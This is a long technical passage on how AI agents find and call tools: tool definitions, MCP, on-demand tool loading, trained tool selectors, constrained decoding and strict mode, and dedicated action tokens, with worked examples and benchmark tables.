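A function's output also affects the agent's next choice. Anthropic found that Claude made fewer mistakes when tools returned readable names, or even simple numbers, instead of long random identifiers. Sometimes the agent needs the identifier, for example to reply to a particular message. Anthropic's solution is an argument with two permitted values, "concise" and "detailed". In its example from the chat program Slack, the detailed result takes 206 tokens and the concise one 72.

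An error message should help the model correct its call. If the model tries to refund 39,900 cents on a 39.90-euro order, "Error 422" doesn't explain what was wrong. A more useful message would be "Order 1182 has only 3990 cents left to refund. Nothing was refunded." The second sentence matters because models usually retry after an error. If the payment system didn't respond, the refund may have gone through, and the message should tell the model to look up the order before repeating the call.

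Developers can find where a definition is failing by reading transcripts. When Anthropic launched web search, it noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by changing the tool's description. The company also had Claude rewrite its internal Slack and Asana tools based on transcripts of failed and successful runs. These versions did better than the human-written ones on test tasks that Claude had not used while rewriting.

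### How finely to divide the work

Programmers often turn each operation of an existing system into a tool, which can produce a poor action vocabulary. To schedule a meeting, an agent might need to call `list_users` and `list_events`, read through everyone's calendar, and then call `create_event`. Anthropic suggests a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it. OpenAI similarly advises merging functions that an agent always calls in sequence. Each merger removes a choice the model could get wrong, but it also removes a combination of actions the model might need. With only `schedule_event`, the agent can't check whether a colleague is free without booking a meeting.

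Anthropic also recommends merging related operations that don't follow one another, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an `action` argument. This advice is more doubtful, because the list of tools gets shorter but the model still has to choose between the same three operations. The operations also need different arguments, so the combined schema has to make most of them optional, which makes contradictory calls possible again. A harness that requires approval by tool name can no longer require it for a merge without also requiring it for a harmless review. It makes more sense to combine operations that need the same arguments and level of supervision.

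Overlapping tools cause problems at any level of detail. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### Publishing tools through MCP

Developers get some of their agents' tool definitions from others. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the company behind a service can describe its tools once for any agent by running a program called an MCP server. The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request, receives the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and passes them to the model. When the model calls one of these tools, the harness forwards the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

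Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now oversees it, according to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*. The project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits. An unknown share of these are automated, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

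The current specification, the fifth, came out on 28 July 2026. Its main change is that servers no longer have to maintain a session with each client. As the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* explains, every request now includes the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities, so any of a company's machines can answer it. This makes large services easier to run.

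MCP saves an agent's designer a great deal of work, but the designer no longer controls how the tools are described. Two servers may both offer a search tool, with descriptions that are clear on their own but hard to tell apart when the agent has both. Servers can label tools that make destructive changes, but those labels are only as reliable as the people who wrote them. Connecting a server also adds all of its tools, including those the agent will never need.

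### What 200 tools cost

The rewritten refund definition is about three times as long as the original. The extra length hardly matters for one tool, but 200 tools at 400 tokens each add 80,000 tokens to every request. A task that takes ten model runs processes 800,000 tokens of definitions, which alone cost $4 without caching at an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens. The definitions also take up 40% of a 200,000-token context window.

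Real definitions can be longer still. In Anthropic's example of an agent connected to five services, 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens, an average of nearly 950 each. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of those tokens. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

Models also choose less accurately from long lists. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude's accuracy drops noticeably at 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Small models have more trouble. Caldeira (2026), in *Improve SLM tool calling without post-training*, tested five locally run models on a catalogue of 443 tools and reports that a model with 8 billion parameters and a short list can outperform one with 70 billion and the full catalogue.

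### Loading definitions on demand

The usual solution is to keep most definitions out of the prompt until the model needs them. Google added this to its Gemini models on 19 November 2026 as a preview feature called Tool Retrieval (Loher and Kassner, *Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API*, 2026). *Google Adds Tool Retrieval to Gemini API to Cut Token Costs* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the shop now has 200 tools, and a customer writes, "My accountant needs our tax number on the bill."

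1. Beforehand, the developer has added a tool called `tool_search` to the request and set `defer_loading` to true on 195 rarely used tools.
2. The model receives the full definitions of the other five tools, but only the names and descriptions of the 195.
3. From these descriptions it picks `invoices_reissue`, which reissues an invoice with corrected billing details, and requests it by name.
4. Google's servers add the argument schema to the conversation.
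5. The model writes the call, and the harness runs it as usual.

Steps 3 to 5, up to the finished call, happen within one request. The schema goes in later in the conversation so that caching still works. A provider can reuse its processing of a prompt only up to the first change, so a new definition at the start would force it to process everything again. Developers can also run the search themselves, for example to offer each employee only the tools that person may use, but each search then adds an exchange between the model and the developer's software.

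Anthropic's version hides more from Claude, which initially receives only the search tool and the tools the developer chose to keep loaded. To find other tools, Claude has to write a query in plain language or as a text pattern such as `get_.*_data`. The service compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of up to 10,000 tools and loads the three to five best matches, which stay available for the rest of the conversation.

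OpenAI's *Tool search* supports both approaches. If a developer defers individual functions, the model still receives their names and descriptions, as with Google. OpenAI prefers that developers put functions into groups, ideally with fewer than ten in each. The model then starts with only the name and description of each group.

How many tokens these methods save depends on what stays in the prompt. The estimates below assume that the five most-used tools remain loaded, that each tool takes 400 tokens, 150 of them for its name and description, and that the task needs one deferred tool.

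| Method | What the model has besides the five loaded tools | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Load everything | 195 full definitions | 80,000 |
| Defer only the schemas | 195 names and descriptions, then 1 schema | about 31,500 |
| Defer groups of up to nine | 22 group descriptions of 50 tokens, then 1 whole group | about 6,700 |
| Search a hidden catalogue | a search tool of 500 tokens, then up to 5 definitions | about 4,500 |

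Deferring only the schemas saves least when tool descriptions are long, and Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers to write long ones. Large catalogues of well-described tools therefore benefit more from being grouped or hidden.

Anthropic reports that, in a set-up with more than 50 MCP tools, tool search reduced the tokens in use before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. On its internal MCP tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less because it was already better at handling the full list. Both models are now old, and today's may gain even less accuracy, but the saving in tokens doesn't depend on how good the model is.

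Anthropic advises against loading tools on demand when an agent has fewer than ten tools or when most requests use all of them, since each search takes time. Its search tool doesn't work with the sample calls that raised accuracy to 90%, so the description of a tool loaded on demand has to explain date formats and other conventions in words.

### A small model trained to select tools

In all of these services, the main model finds its own tools. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, tested whether a much smaller model could do this. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

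The small model first splits a request into steps, such as booking a flight and finding a hotel. For each step, an ordinary search program scores every tool in the catalogue and passes at most 15 to the small model. By default it uses BM25, which counts words shared by the query and the tool's documentation and gives rare words more weight. The small model reads these candidates and picks one, so it never has more than 15 definitions in its context, however large the catalogue is.

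Training began with about 20,000 requests for which Llama-4-Maverick, a model from Meta with 402 billion parameters, had written worked solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for splitting and picking. A pick earned 1 if it was exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. For splitting, let $n$ be the number of steps, $N$ the number of tools needed, $c$ the number of steps whose search found a needed tool that no earlier step had claimed, and $\rho_i$ that tool's rank in the results. Then

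$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\frac{1}{\rho_i}, \qquad R = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps, two of which find a needed tool, at ranks 1 and 2. Precision is then 0.67, recall is 0.75 and the reward is 0.71. Dropping the useless step would raise the reward to 0.86. The model therefore learns to write steps that work well as search queries, without anyone labelling plans as good or bad.

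Zhou and colleagues trained their models only on ToolBench G3, a collection of 1,419 tools, then tested them on four other collections. A request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model with the best of several prompting methods for Maverick.

| Collection | Tools to search | Maverick, prompted | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
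|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 1,419 | 30.6% | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| ToolBench G2 | 11,474 | 20.8% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
| Gorilla | 43–907 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 29.9% |
| CRAFT | 180–525 | 47.9% | 53.4% | 69.0% |
| TaskBench | 23–40 | 80.6% | 55.3% | 72.8% |

Even the smallest version reached 37.6% on G3. TaskBench is the exception, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that splitting its requests takes some knowledge of the subject. TaskBench has only 103 requests, so the gap amounts to eight.

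Part of the gain on G3 may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. Maverick had edited the answer key to remove tools it judged unnecessary. The trained models were trained on thousands of examples of that key, while the prompted Maverick was given very few. But Gorilla and CRAFT use their original answers, and the trained model led there too. Maverick dates from April 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model can match a current one.

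When Zhou and colleagues always took BM25's top result instead of letting the model pick, success fell by about 13 percentage points. Giving the model more candidates helped up to 20, but 30 brought no further improvement. Replacing BM25 with a search program trained on ToolBench raised success at every model size, without retraining the small models.

### When the needed tool is never loaded

With any form of search, an agent can call a tool only if the search found it. For a single tool,

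$$P(\text{called}) = P(\text{loaded}) \times P(\text{called} \mid \text{loaded})$$

A better model can make better use of the tools a search returns, but it can't make up for tools the search misses unless it also writes better queries. If a search finds each needed tool 95% of the time and misses are independent, a task that needs three tools can succeed at most 86% of the time.

The message from the customer who wanted a tax number on the bill has no important word in common with the description "Reissues an invoice with corrected billing details", so a search for her exact words finds nothing. A capable model would probably search for "invoice" instead. But Anthropic's pattern search is case-sensitive by default, so even a sensible query can fail to match.

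Moon, Jha and colleagues (2024) studied this mismatch for searches that compare meanings in *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space*. Such a search turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They found that the embeddings of user requests and tool descriptions lay far apart, even when the tool was the right one. Their method, Tool2Vec, represents each tool by the average embedding of requests that call for it, such as "What is Anna's email address?" Together with a second model that re-examined the candidates, their methods raised the share of needed tools found by up to 27 percentage points on ToolBench. A new tool has no example requests yet, so a person or a language model has to write them.

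When a search fails to return the right tool, the failure is hard to recognise from the agent's behaviour. The agent may tell the customer that the shop can't change invoices, or it may use the nearest tool it has, perhaps by cancelling the order and creating a new one. Either response looks like poor judgement by the model. To find the cause, the developer has to log every search and what it returned.

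Zhou and colleagues' method is particularly vulnerable to missing tools because it searches once per step. If no tool scores above a threshold, it skips the step, and if the right tool isn't among the 15 candidates, the model can only pick a wrong one. Their strict scoring penalizes an extra tool as much as a missing one. But for an agent that will read the definitions before acting, an extra tool adds a few hundred tokens, while a missing one makes the task impossible, so a designer should load a few more tools than seem necessary.

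Other precautions take little effort. Anthropic recommends adding customers' wording to the tool descriptions and listing in the system prompt the kinds of tools available, to guide the model's searches. The harness can allow a second search when the first finds nothing suitable. A tool that hands the conversation to a person should always be loaded, so that the agent still has an appropriate action when every search fails.

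## Making every function call well-formed

A model that has found the right tool can still write a call that doesn't fit the tool's schema. It may misspell an argument, put a number in quotation marks or add a field that doesn't exist. Developers can ask the model for the right format and have the harness check each call afterwards, or they can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format as the model writes.

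### Checking afterwards

Checking works with any model and any rule a programmer can write, including rules that no schema can express, such as a limit on refunds per customer. But each retry takes another model run, and the failed call stays in the transcript.

Even a low error rate adds up, because agents make many calls. If 99% of calls are valid and errors are independent, the chance that 50 calls in a row are valid is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. A harness that stopped at the first invalid call would fail in about 40% of runs. With one retry per call, 99.5% of runs would avoid this failure. That assumes the retry is as likely to succeed as any other call, which is optimistic, since whatever in the transcript caused the first error is still there.

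### From a schema to a mask

For constrained decoding, software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. While the model writes, a parser tracks the current position in the grammar. Before each token, the parser works out which tokens could come next and produces a mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as permitted or forbidden. The software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so softmax gives it a probability of zero, and the sampler draws from the remaining tokens.

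Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a division. If $V_C(s)$ is the set of tokens permitted after the text $s$, then each permitted token $v$ gets the probability

$$\pi_C(v \mid s) = \frac{\pi(v \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in V_C(s)} \pi(u \mid s)$$

and every other token gets zero. Suppose the model has written `{"order_id": 1182, "` and is about to name the next argument. It gives a probability of 0.6 to `customer`, which begins no argument in the schema, 0.3 to `amount` and 0.1 to `reason`. The permitted tokens add up to 0.4, so after masking the three probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. `amount` is still three times as likely as `reason`.

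Checking 100,000 or more tokens at every step would be slow. The 2024 program XGrammar does most of this checking in advance (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *XGrammar-2*). For each position in the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always permitted, tokens that are never permitted, and tokens whose validity depends on the wider context. The last group exists because token boundaries don't always match the grammar's. For example, a single token may close one part of the grammar and begin the next. Only this small group needs checking while the model writes.

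### Grammars for tools that change

Preparing the masks took XGrammar more than a second in a test with realistic function calls. This delay hardly matters when thousands of requests share one schema, but an agent's tools may differ from one request to the next, especially if the agent loads their definitions on demand. Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar appeared twice, but about 80% of the grammars' parts did.

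The program XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars instead of whole ones. It computes a fingerprint from each part's structure and reuses the stored masks whenever the same fingerprint appears, even in a different tool. It computes most masks only when the model reaches the relevant part of the grammar, since an agent with 100 tools will probably call only a few of them. It also handles length limits specially, because a field of up to 500 characters would otherwise need a separate set of masks for each possible length.

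XGrammar-2 can also switch grammars in the middle of a response. An agent may write a sentence to the customer, call a tool and then write another sentence. XGrammar-2 leaves the text unconstrained until the model generates a tag that opens a call. If the tag names `issue_refund`, it applies the grammar for that tool's arguments and removes it when the call ends.

These changes cut the preparation time to about 10 milliseconds. Total response times fell to about a seventh of XGrammar's, within 6% of unconstrained generation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a somewhat larger slowdown on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Two 8-billion-parameter models produced 5% to 21% fewer tokens per second under a JSON grammar. Verma had expected the speed to halve, based on older estimates.

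Designs that give each tool a short code of several tokens can base masking on a tree of the permitted codes instead of a grammar.

### Strict mode and the invented fields

Commercial services offer constrained decoding as a setting called strict mode. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool's name exists and that the arguments fit the schema. Without strict mode, if a booking tool expects a number of passengers, Claude might write "two" or put the 2 in quotation marks. Strict mode supports only part of the schema language, and Ronacher notes that Anthropic's service rejects tool definitions that are too complex. Jev, the decision system described earlier, guarantees types without masking text.

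Ronacher looked into strict mode because of the invented fields mentioned earlier, which appeared in Pi, a programming harness. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a third, such as `matchCase`, `notes` or `cost`. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake.

The error occurred only in longer sessions, when the model had read files and diagnosed a problem before writing an edit of several lines. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher needed another user's transcripts to reproduce the error. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. With strict mode on, the errors disappeared.

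Ronacher hypothesizes that the stray fields come from training. Anthropic's own programming harness, Claude Code, accepts alternative argument names, converts types and discards unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something similar, a call with a stray field still completes the task and earns the reward, so the model never learns to leave the field out. Claude Code's edit tool also has an optional third field, `replace_all`. Ronacher guesses that the model has learned to produce another field after the replacement text, but Pi's schema provides no name for it, so the model makes one up each time.

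This would explain why the names vary so much and why they come right at the end of the replacement, where the model has to choose between a closing brace and a comma. It would also explain why only newer models are affected. But Anthropic doesn't publish its training set-up, so nobody outside the company can check.

Pi could discard unknown fields, as Claude Code does. Discarding `notes` would be harmless, but discarding `matchCase` may make the edit run differently from what the call specified. The mask avoids this problem by preventing the model from generating unknown fields.

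### When the mask changes the answer

Masking works best when the content is right and only the form is wrong, as in Ronacher's case. It can do worse when the schema rules out the answer the model would otherwise give.

Suppose a parcel never arrived, and the model's most likely reason for the refund is "undelivered". The shop's list of reasons includes "unwanted" and "other", but not "undelivered". The model gives the token `un` a probability of 0.9 and `other` 0.1. After `un`, it continues with `delivered` 90% of the time and `wanted` 10% of the time. The mask allows `un` because "unwanted" begins that way. At the next step it blocks `delivered`, so the model has to output `wanted`. The shop then records nine out of ten such refunds as unwanted goods.

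Without a mask, the model writes "unwanted" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "other" with a probability of 0.1. Among valid answers alone, "other" is therefore more likely, with a share of 0.1/0.19, or 53%.

| Procedure | "undelivered" (invalid) | "unwanted" | "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Mask | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Discard invalid answers and draw again | 0% | 47% | 53% |

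In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call masking myopic because it checks only whether the next token is permitted, not how likely the model is to reach a valid answer from there. Sampling whole answers until one is valid avoids the distortion but takes about five attempts on average in this example. Several sampling methods approximate the same result with less computation. A simpler fix in this case is to add "undelivered" to the list.

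Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, provided that the constraint permits the answer and that the prompt and any reasoning beforehand stay the same. The probability of the correct answer is its old probability divided by the product of the $Z$ values at each step, none of which exceeds 1. The table is consistent with this, since "other" has 10% both with and without the mask. But the proof compares masking with no check at all. A harness that checked afterwards would have caught the 81% of answers that were invalid, whereas masking turns them into valid but false entries.

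### Strict formats and reasoning

Researchers have also argued about whether models reason less well when they have to answer in a strict format. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and had them answer freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. The loss seems to come from shorter reasoning, since 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly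 in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two.

Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed as well or nearly as well when asked to use a particular format. But when the service forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer in XML, its score on the mathematics questions fell by 59 points, because it filled in placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" without doing the calculation. Under a JSON constraint, it did as well as before.

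Verma switched off the separate thinking step in three open-weight models, tested them on 200 math word problems, and found almost the reverse of Lee and colleagues' result.

| Model | Free answer | Asked for JSON | Forced into JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here, asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcing it caused Llama-3.1-8B to miss a quarter of the problems. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that constrained models matched or outperformed unconstrained ones when the prompt and output format were the same. Some of their grammars contained hints about the answer, though. For example, in a task about joining the last letters of four names, the grammar required exactly four letters. Such hints helped more consistently than the format rules did.

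These results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues' proof holds the reasoning fixed and constrains only the answer. A model that is only asked for JSON can still write out its calculation first, but a grammar that applies from the first token prevents this, which may be what happened to Llama. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises the same concern about models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write down intermediate results and have to fit them into field names and quoted strings.

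The remedy is to constrain only what comes after the reasoning, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes. Function calls suit this well. In the gpt-oss format, for example, the model finishes reasoning before it writes the call, so the software can start masking invalid tokens where the call's header marks the content as JSON. The evidence is indirect, since Lee and colleagues warn against applying their figures to function calling, but there is little reason to expect strict mode to harm a model that has already finished reasoning.

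### Valid calls that are still wrong

A function call can fit the schema and still be wrong, such as a refund for order 1128 instead of 1182. Li and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by running four Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with and without XGrammar-2.

| Model | Valid, no mask | Correct, no mask | Valid, mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
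| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

The largest model gained 40 points, so it had evidently been choosing calls well but formatting them badly. For the smallest model, 78% of calls became valid but only 27% became correct. Even when every call was valid, 14% to 67% were still wrong.

Masking does not improve accuracy when a model's calls are already valid. Verma tested Llama-3.1-8B on a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark, in a set-up where all its calls were valid without the schema constraint. Adding the constraint left accuracy at 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised validity from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52% to 57.5%, so only about a third of the repaired calls were correct.

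The remaining errors are mostly in the arguments. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists calls in which a model chose a permitted but wrong value, or left out an optional argument it could have inferred from the request. Some rules are also missing from the grammar. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) notes that Google Calendar's documentation gives the limit of 250 entries per page of results only in the description text. The schema sets no maximum, so a call that asks for 1,000 is valid under the schema.

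Anthropic advertises that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry calls, which is true for types and field names. The harness still has to check the values against the real system. For example, it needs a shop's database to confirm that order 1182 belongs to the customer asking about it.

A grammar can also rule out the best response. If it requires a tool's name, the model can't decline to act. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found that adding "None" to the list of permitted names doesn't fully solve this problem. He tested three small Qwen3 models on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that didn't. For the smallest model in English, restricting a one-line answer to the permitted names raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43%, but cut correct refusals from 59% to 35.5%. Larger models may behave differently, but a team that uses such a constraint should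 also test it on requests that need no action.

Constraining an agent's replies can stop it from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traced cases in which this happened to open-weight models because the developer had required JSON replies. The reply grammar forbade the tokens that open a tool call, so the models wrote valid JSON without looking anything up, and the software gave no warning. Anthropic's service allows constrained replies and strict tool calls in the same request. Developers who run their own models need a grammar that permits both JSON replies and tool calls.

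## Giving actions their own tokens

Strict mode keeps a model from misspelling a tool's name. Action tokens remove the need to spell the name, but a developer first has to add them to the vocabulary and train the model to use them.

### Adding a row for each action

The last layer of a language model is the output matrix, which has one row for every token. The model processes the text so far into an internal state $h$, a list of about 4,096 numbers in a mid-sized model. The dot product of a token's row and $h$ is that token's logit. A developer can add an action by adding a row to the matrix.

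Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, did this for tools. In their notation, the probability of the next token becomes

$$P(t_i \mid t_{<i}) = \mathrm{softmax}([W_\nu; W_\tau]\, h_{i-1})$$

where $W_\nu$ contains the rows of the ordinary tokens, $W_\tau$ contains the rows of the tools, and the semicolon means that one is stacked on the other. Words and tools compete in the same softmax. The model writes ordinary text until a tool's token becomes the likeliest way to continue.

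Hao and colleagues froze the model and trained only the new rows. Their training examples were ordinary texts in which a tool's token replaced the tool's result. In "the area is 256 square feet", for example, the model should predict the `square` tool's token after "is", where the number begins. Training ignores the remaining digits because the tool will supply them.

Training only the new rows takes little compute because they come after all the other layers, so the software never has to calculate how to change those layers. For 13 arithmetic tools and a model of 7 billion parameters, training took two minutes on one consumer graphics card. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights throughout the model, took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards. The model answered 62% of one-step questions correctly with LoRA, compared with 55% with the new rows.

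When the model picks a tool's token, the harness pauses generation and switches to another prompt, which contains worked examples of that tool. The model completes the arguments there as text, say 16 for `square`. The harness then runs the tool, inserts the result, 256, into the original text and lets the model continue from there.

With a 33-billion-parameter model and the same 13 tools, this method answered 73% of one-step questions and 15% of longer ones, while ReAct answered 57% and 6%. With only four tools, the two methods performed about equally, at 33% and 32%.

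The gain was larger in VirtualHome, a simulated household in which the agent's plan is a list of verbs and objects. Hao and colleagues added 58 tokens: 25 verbs, 32 objects and one that ends the plan. Plans made with these tokens reached the right final state in 68% of tasks, compared with 20% for prompting and 38% for the best alternative. One task's instructions mentioned sitting at a desk, and every other method produced a plan to `SIT` on the desk. In VirtualHome, `SIT` means "sit on", and desks don't count as seats. The new tokens encoded this rule after training on demonstrations, so the plan made with them used a chair.

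The description of `SIT` could have explained the same rule in a sentence, and a current model would probably follow it. The models Hao and colleagues used were much worse at learning tools from descriptions. They could also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for descriptions and examples of about 30 tools. Neither limit applies to today's large models.

Prompt length and speed still matter on a phone. *Octopus v2* (2024) used "functional tokens" in a 2-billion-parameter model that runs on the device. The developers trained the model to connect each function's description with its token, so the prompt no longer has to include the descriptions. The review *On-Device Language Models* (2024) reports that this shortened the prompt by 95% and that a function call took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on a standard Android phone. The model also beat GPT-4 on accuracy and speed, though that comparison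 is now old.

### Starting values for the new rows

The developer has to give each new row initial values before training. In *ToolTok*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to set these values for an agent that operates screens. One of the agent's tokens, `MOVE_UP_FAR`, moves the cursor up by 500 pixels.

Zeros and random numbers are the simplest starting values for a new token's row, but they carry no information about the action. Averaging the rows of related words, here "move", "up", "north" and "far", gives the token a rough meaning. But when those rows point in different directions, their average tends to be shorter than they are. The average of four perpendicular rows of length 1 has length 0.5. Halving the length of a row in the output matrix also halves its logit.

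Wang and colleagues therefore stretch the average to the typical length of a row. If $c_v$ is the average for token $v$ and $\bar{R}$ is the mean length of the model's original rows, the new row is

$$e_v = \bar{R}\,\frac{c_v}{\lVert c_v \rVert}$$

After the same training, the four versions scored as follows on three tests of finding and operating the right element on a screen.

| Starting values | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-Pro | Mind2Web, simplified |
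|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 55.2% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| Random | 56.4% | 22.1% | 16.5% |
| Average of related words | 68.5% | 32.9% | 19.0% |
| Average, stretched | 87.6% | 50.2% | 29.3% |

The differences are large partly because the team had little data, about 5,000 artificial examples and 2,000 real ones at most. With hundreds of thousands of examples, training can make up for a random start.

Starting values also affect ordinary text, particularly when there are many new tokens. Suppose the most likely word has a logit of 12 and the other words have negligible probability. A new token whose row is all zeros has a logit of 0, so it gets very little probability by itself, but 47,000 such tokens would together take 22%. Training has to lower their logits, or the software has to mask the tokens while the model writes prose.

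### One token for each of 47,000 tools

In *ToolGen*, Renxi Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 47,000 tools in the ToolBench collection its own token and trained a model to produce the right one from a request. At 400 tokens each, the tools' descriptions would take up about 19 million tokens, far more than any prompt can hold. The trained model chooses a tool without needing those descriptions in its prompt or a separate search program.

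Adding 47,000 tokens to the 128,256 in Llama-3-8B makes its vocabulary 37% larger. Each new token adds a row of 4,096 numbers to the model's output matrix, or about 193 million parameters for all 47,000. The input matrix, which turns tokens into numbers, grows by the same amount, so the total is about 385 million parameters, or 5% of the model. The same arithmetic fits the figures in *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), a study of medical summaries in which 13,523 extra tokens added 110 million parameters to a Llama model. Reusing some existing tokens that the model had barely learned saved 12 million of these.

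A server can easily hold another 385 million parameters, but having to learn each token separately is a more serious problem. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent asking whether it's a good day to take a child to the park. A good answer needs both the weather and the air quality. Among 47,000 tools, any particular pair rarely appears together in the training data, and the tokens themselves don't show which tools are useful together.

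### Short codes instead of single tokens

ToolWeaver, published in January 2026, represents each tool as a short sequence of tokens drawn from several lists called codebooks. With $L$ codebooks of $K$ codes each, the vocabulary grows by $L \times K$ tokens and can represent up to $K^L$ tools. Fang and colleagues use two codebooks of 1,024 codes each, so adding 2,048 tokens is enough to represent up to 1,048,576 tools.

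To assign the codes, the software first computes an embedding of each tool's documentation, as in a search by meaning. It finds the entry in the first codebook closest to this list of numbers, subtracts it, and then finds the entry in the second codebook closest to what is left over:

$$k_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_l - v_{l,k} \rVert^2, \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l - v_{l,k_l}$$

Here $r_l$ is the remainder at level $l$, and $v_{l,k}$ is entry $k$ of codebook $l$. As an example with single numbers instead of lists, suppose a tool is at 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The closest entry in the first codebook is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3, and the closest entry to that remainder in the second codebook is 2. The first code gives the tool's rough location, and the second refines it.

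The codebooks themselves are learned, and this is where Fang and colleagues bring in how people use the tools. They count how often each pair of tools appears in the same recorded task and compute a similarity

$$A_{uv} = \frac{C_{uv}}{\sqrt{C_{uu}\,C_{vv}}}$$

where $C_{uv}$ is the number of times tools $u$ and $v$ appear together, and $C_{uu}$ and $C_{vv}$ are their separate totals. If a weather tool appears 100 times, an air-quality tool 25 times and both together 20 times, the similarity is 0.4. Training penalizes codebooks that put similar tools far apart, so tools used together tend to share a first code. A further rule spreads the tools evenly over the last codebook, to prevent two of them from ending up with the same sequence.

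Some of the resulting groups are easy to recognise. One first code covers 97 tools, all for the video game Guild Wars 2, and another covers 92 tools for music charts. A third covers health calculators. In one recorded task, the model called three body-mass calculators in a row, for standard, metric and imperial units. All three calls began with the health-calculator code and differed only in their second code.

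These codes are new to the model, so their embedding rows start out random. Fang and colleagues trained the whole model on about 490,000 pairs of requests and tools, and then on 183,000 recordings of complete tasks. While the model picks a tool, the software uses a prefix tree to look up which codes can come next and masks all the others. After the health code, for instance, the model can only produce the second code of a health tool. Once the model has picked a tool, the harness shows it the tool's documentation, and the model writes the arguments as text. The codes therefore do the same job as the search in a tool-retrieval service, but the model finds the tool using what it learned in training.

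### How well the codes work

Fang and colleagues compared ToolWeaver with ToolGen on the full collection of 46,985 tools, using Llama-3-8B for both. "First choice right" is essentially the share of requests for which the top-ranked tool was one the request needed.

| Type of request | First choice right, ToolGen | First choice right, ToolWeaver | Tasks completed, ToolGen | Tasks completed, ToolWeaver |
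|---|---|---|---|---|
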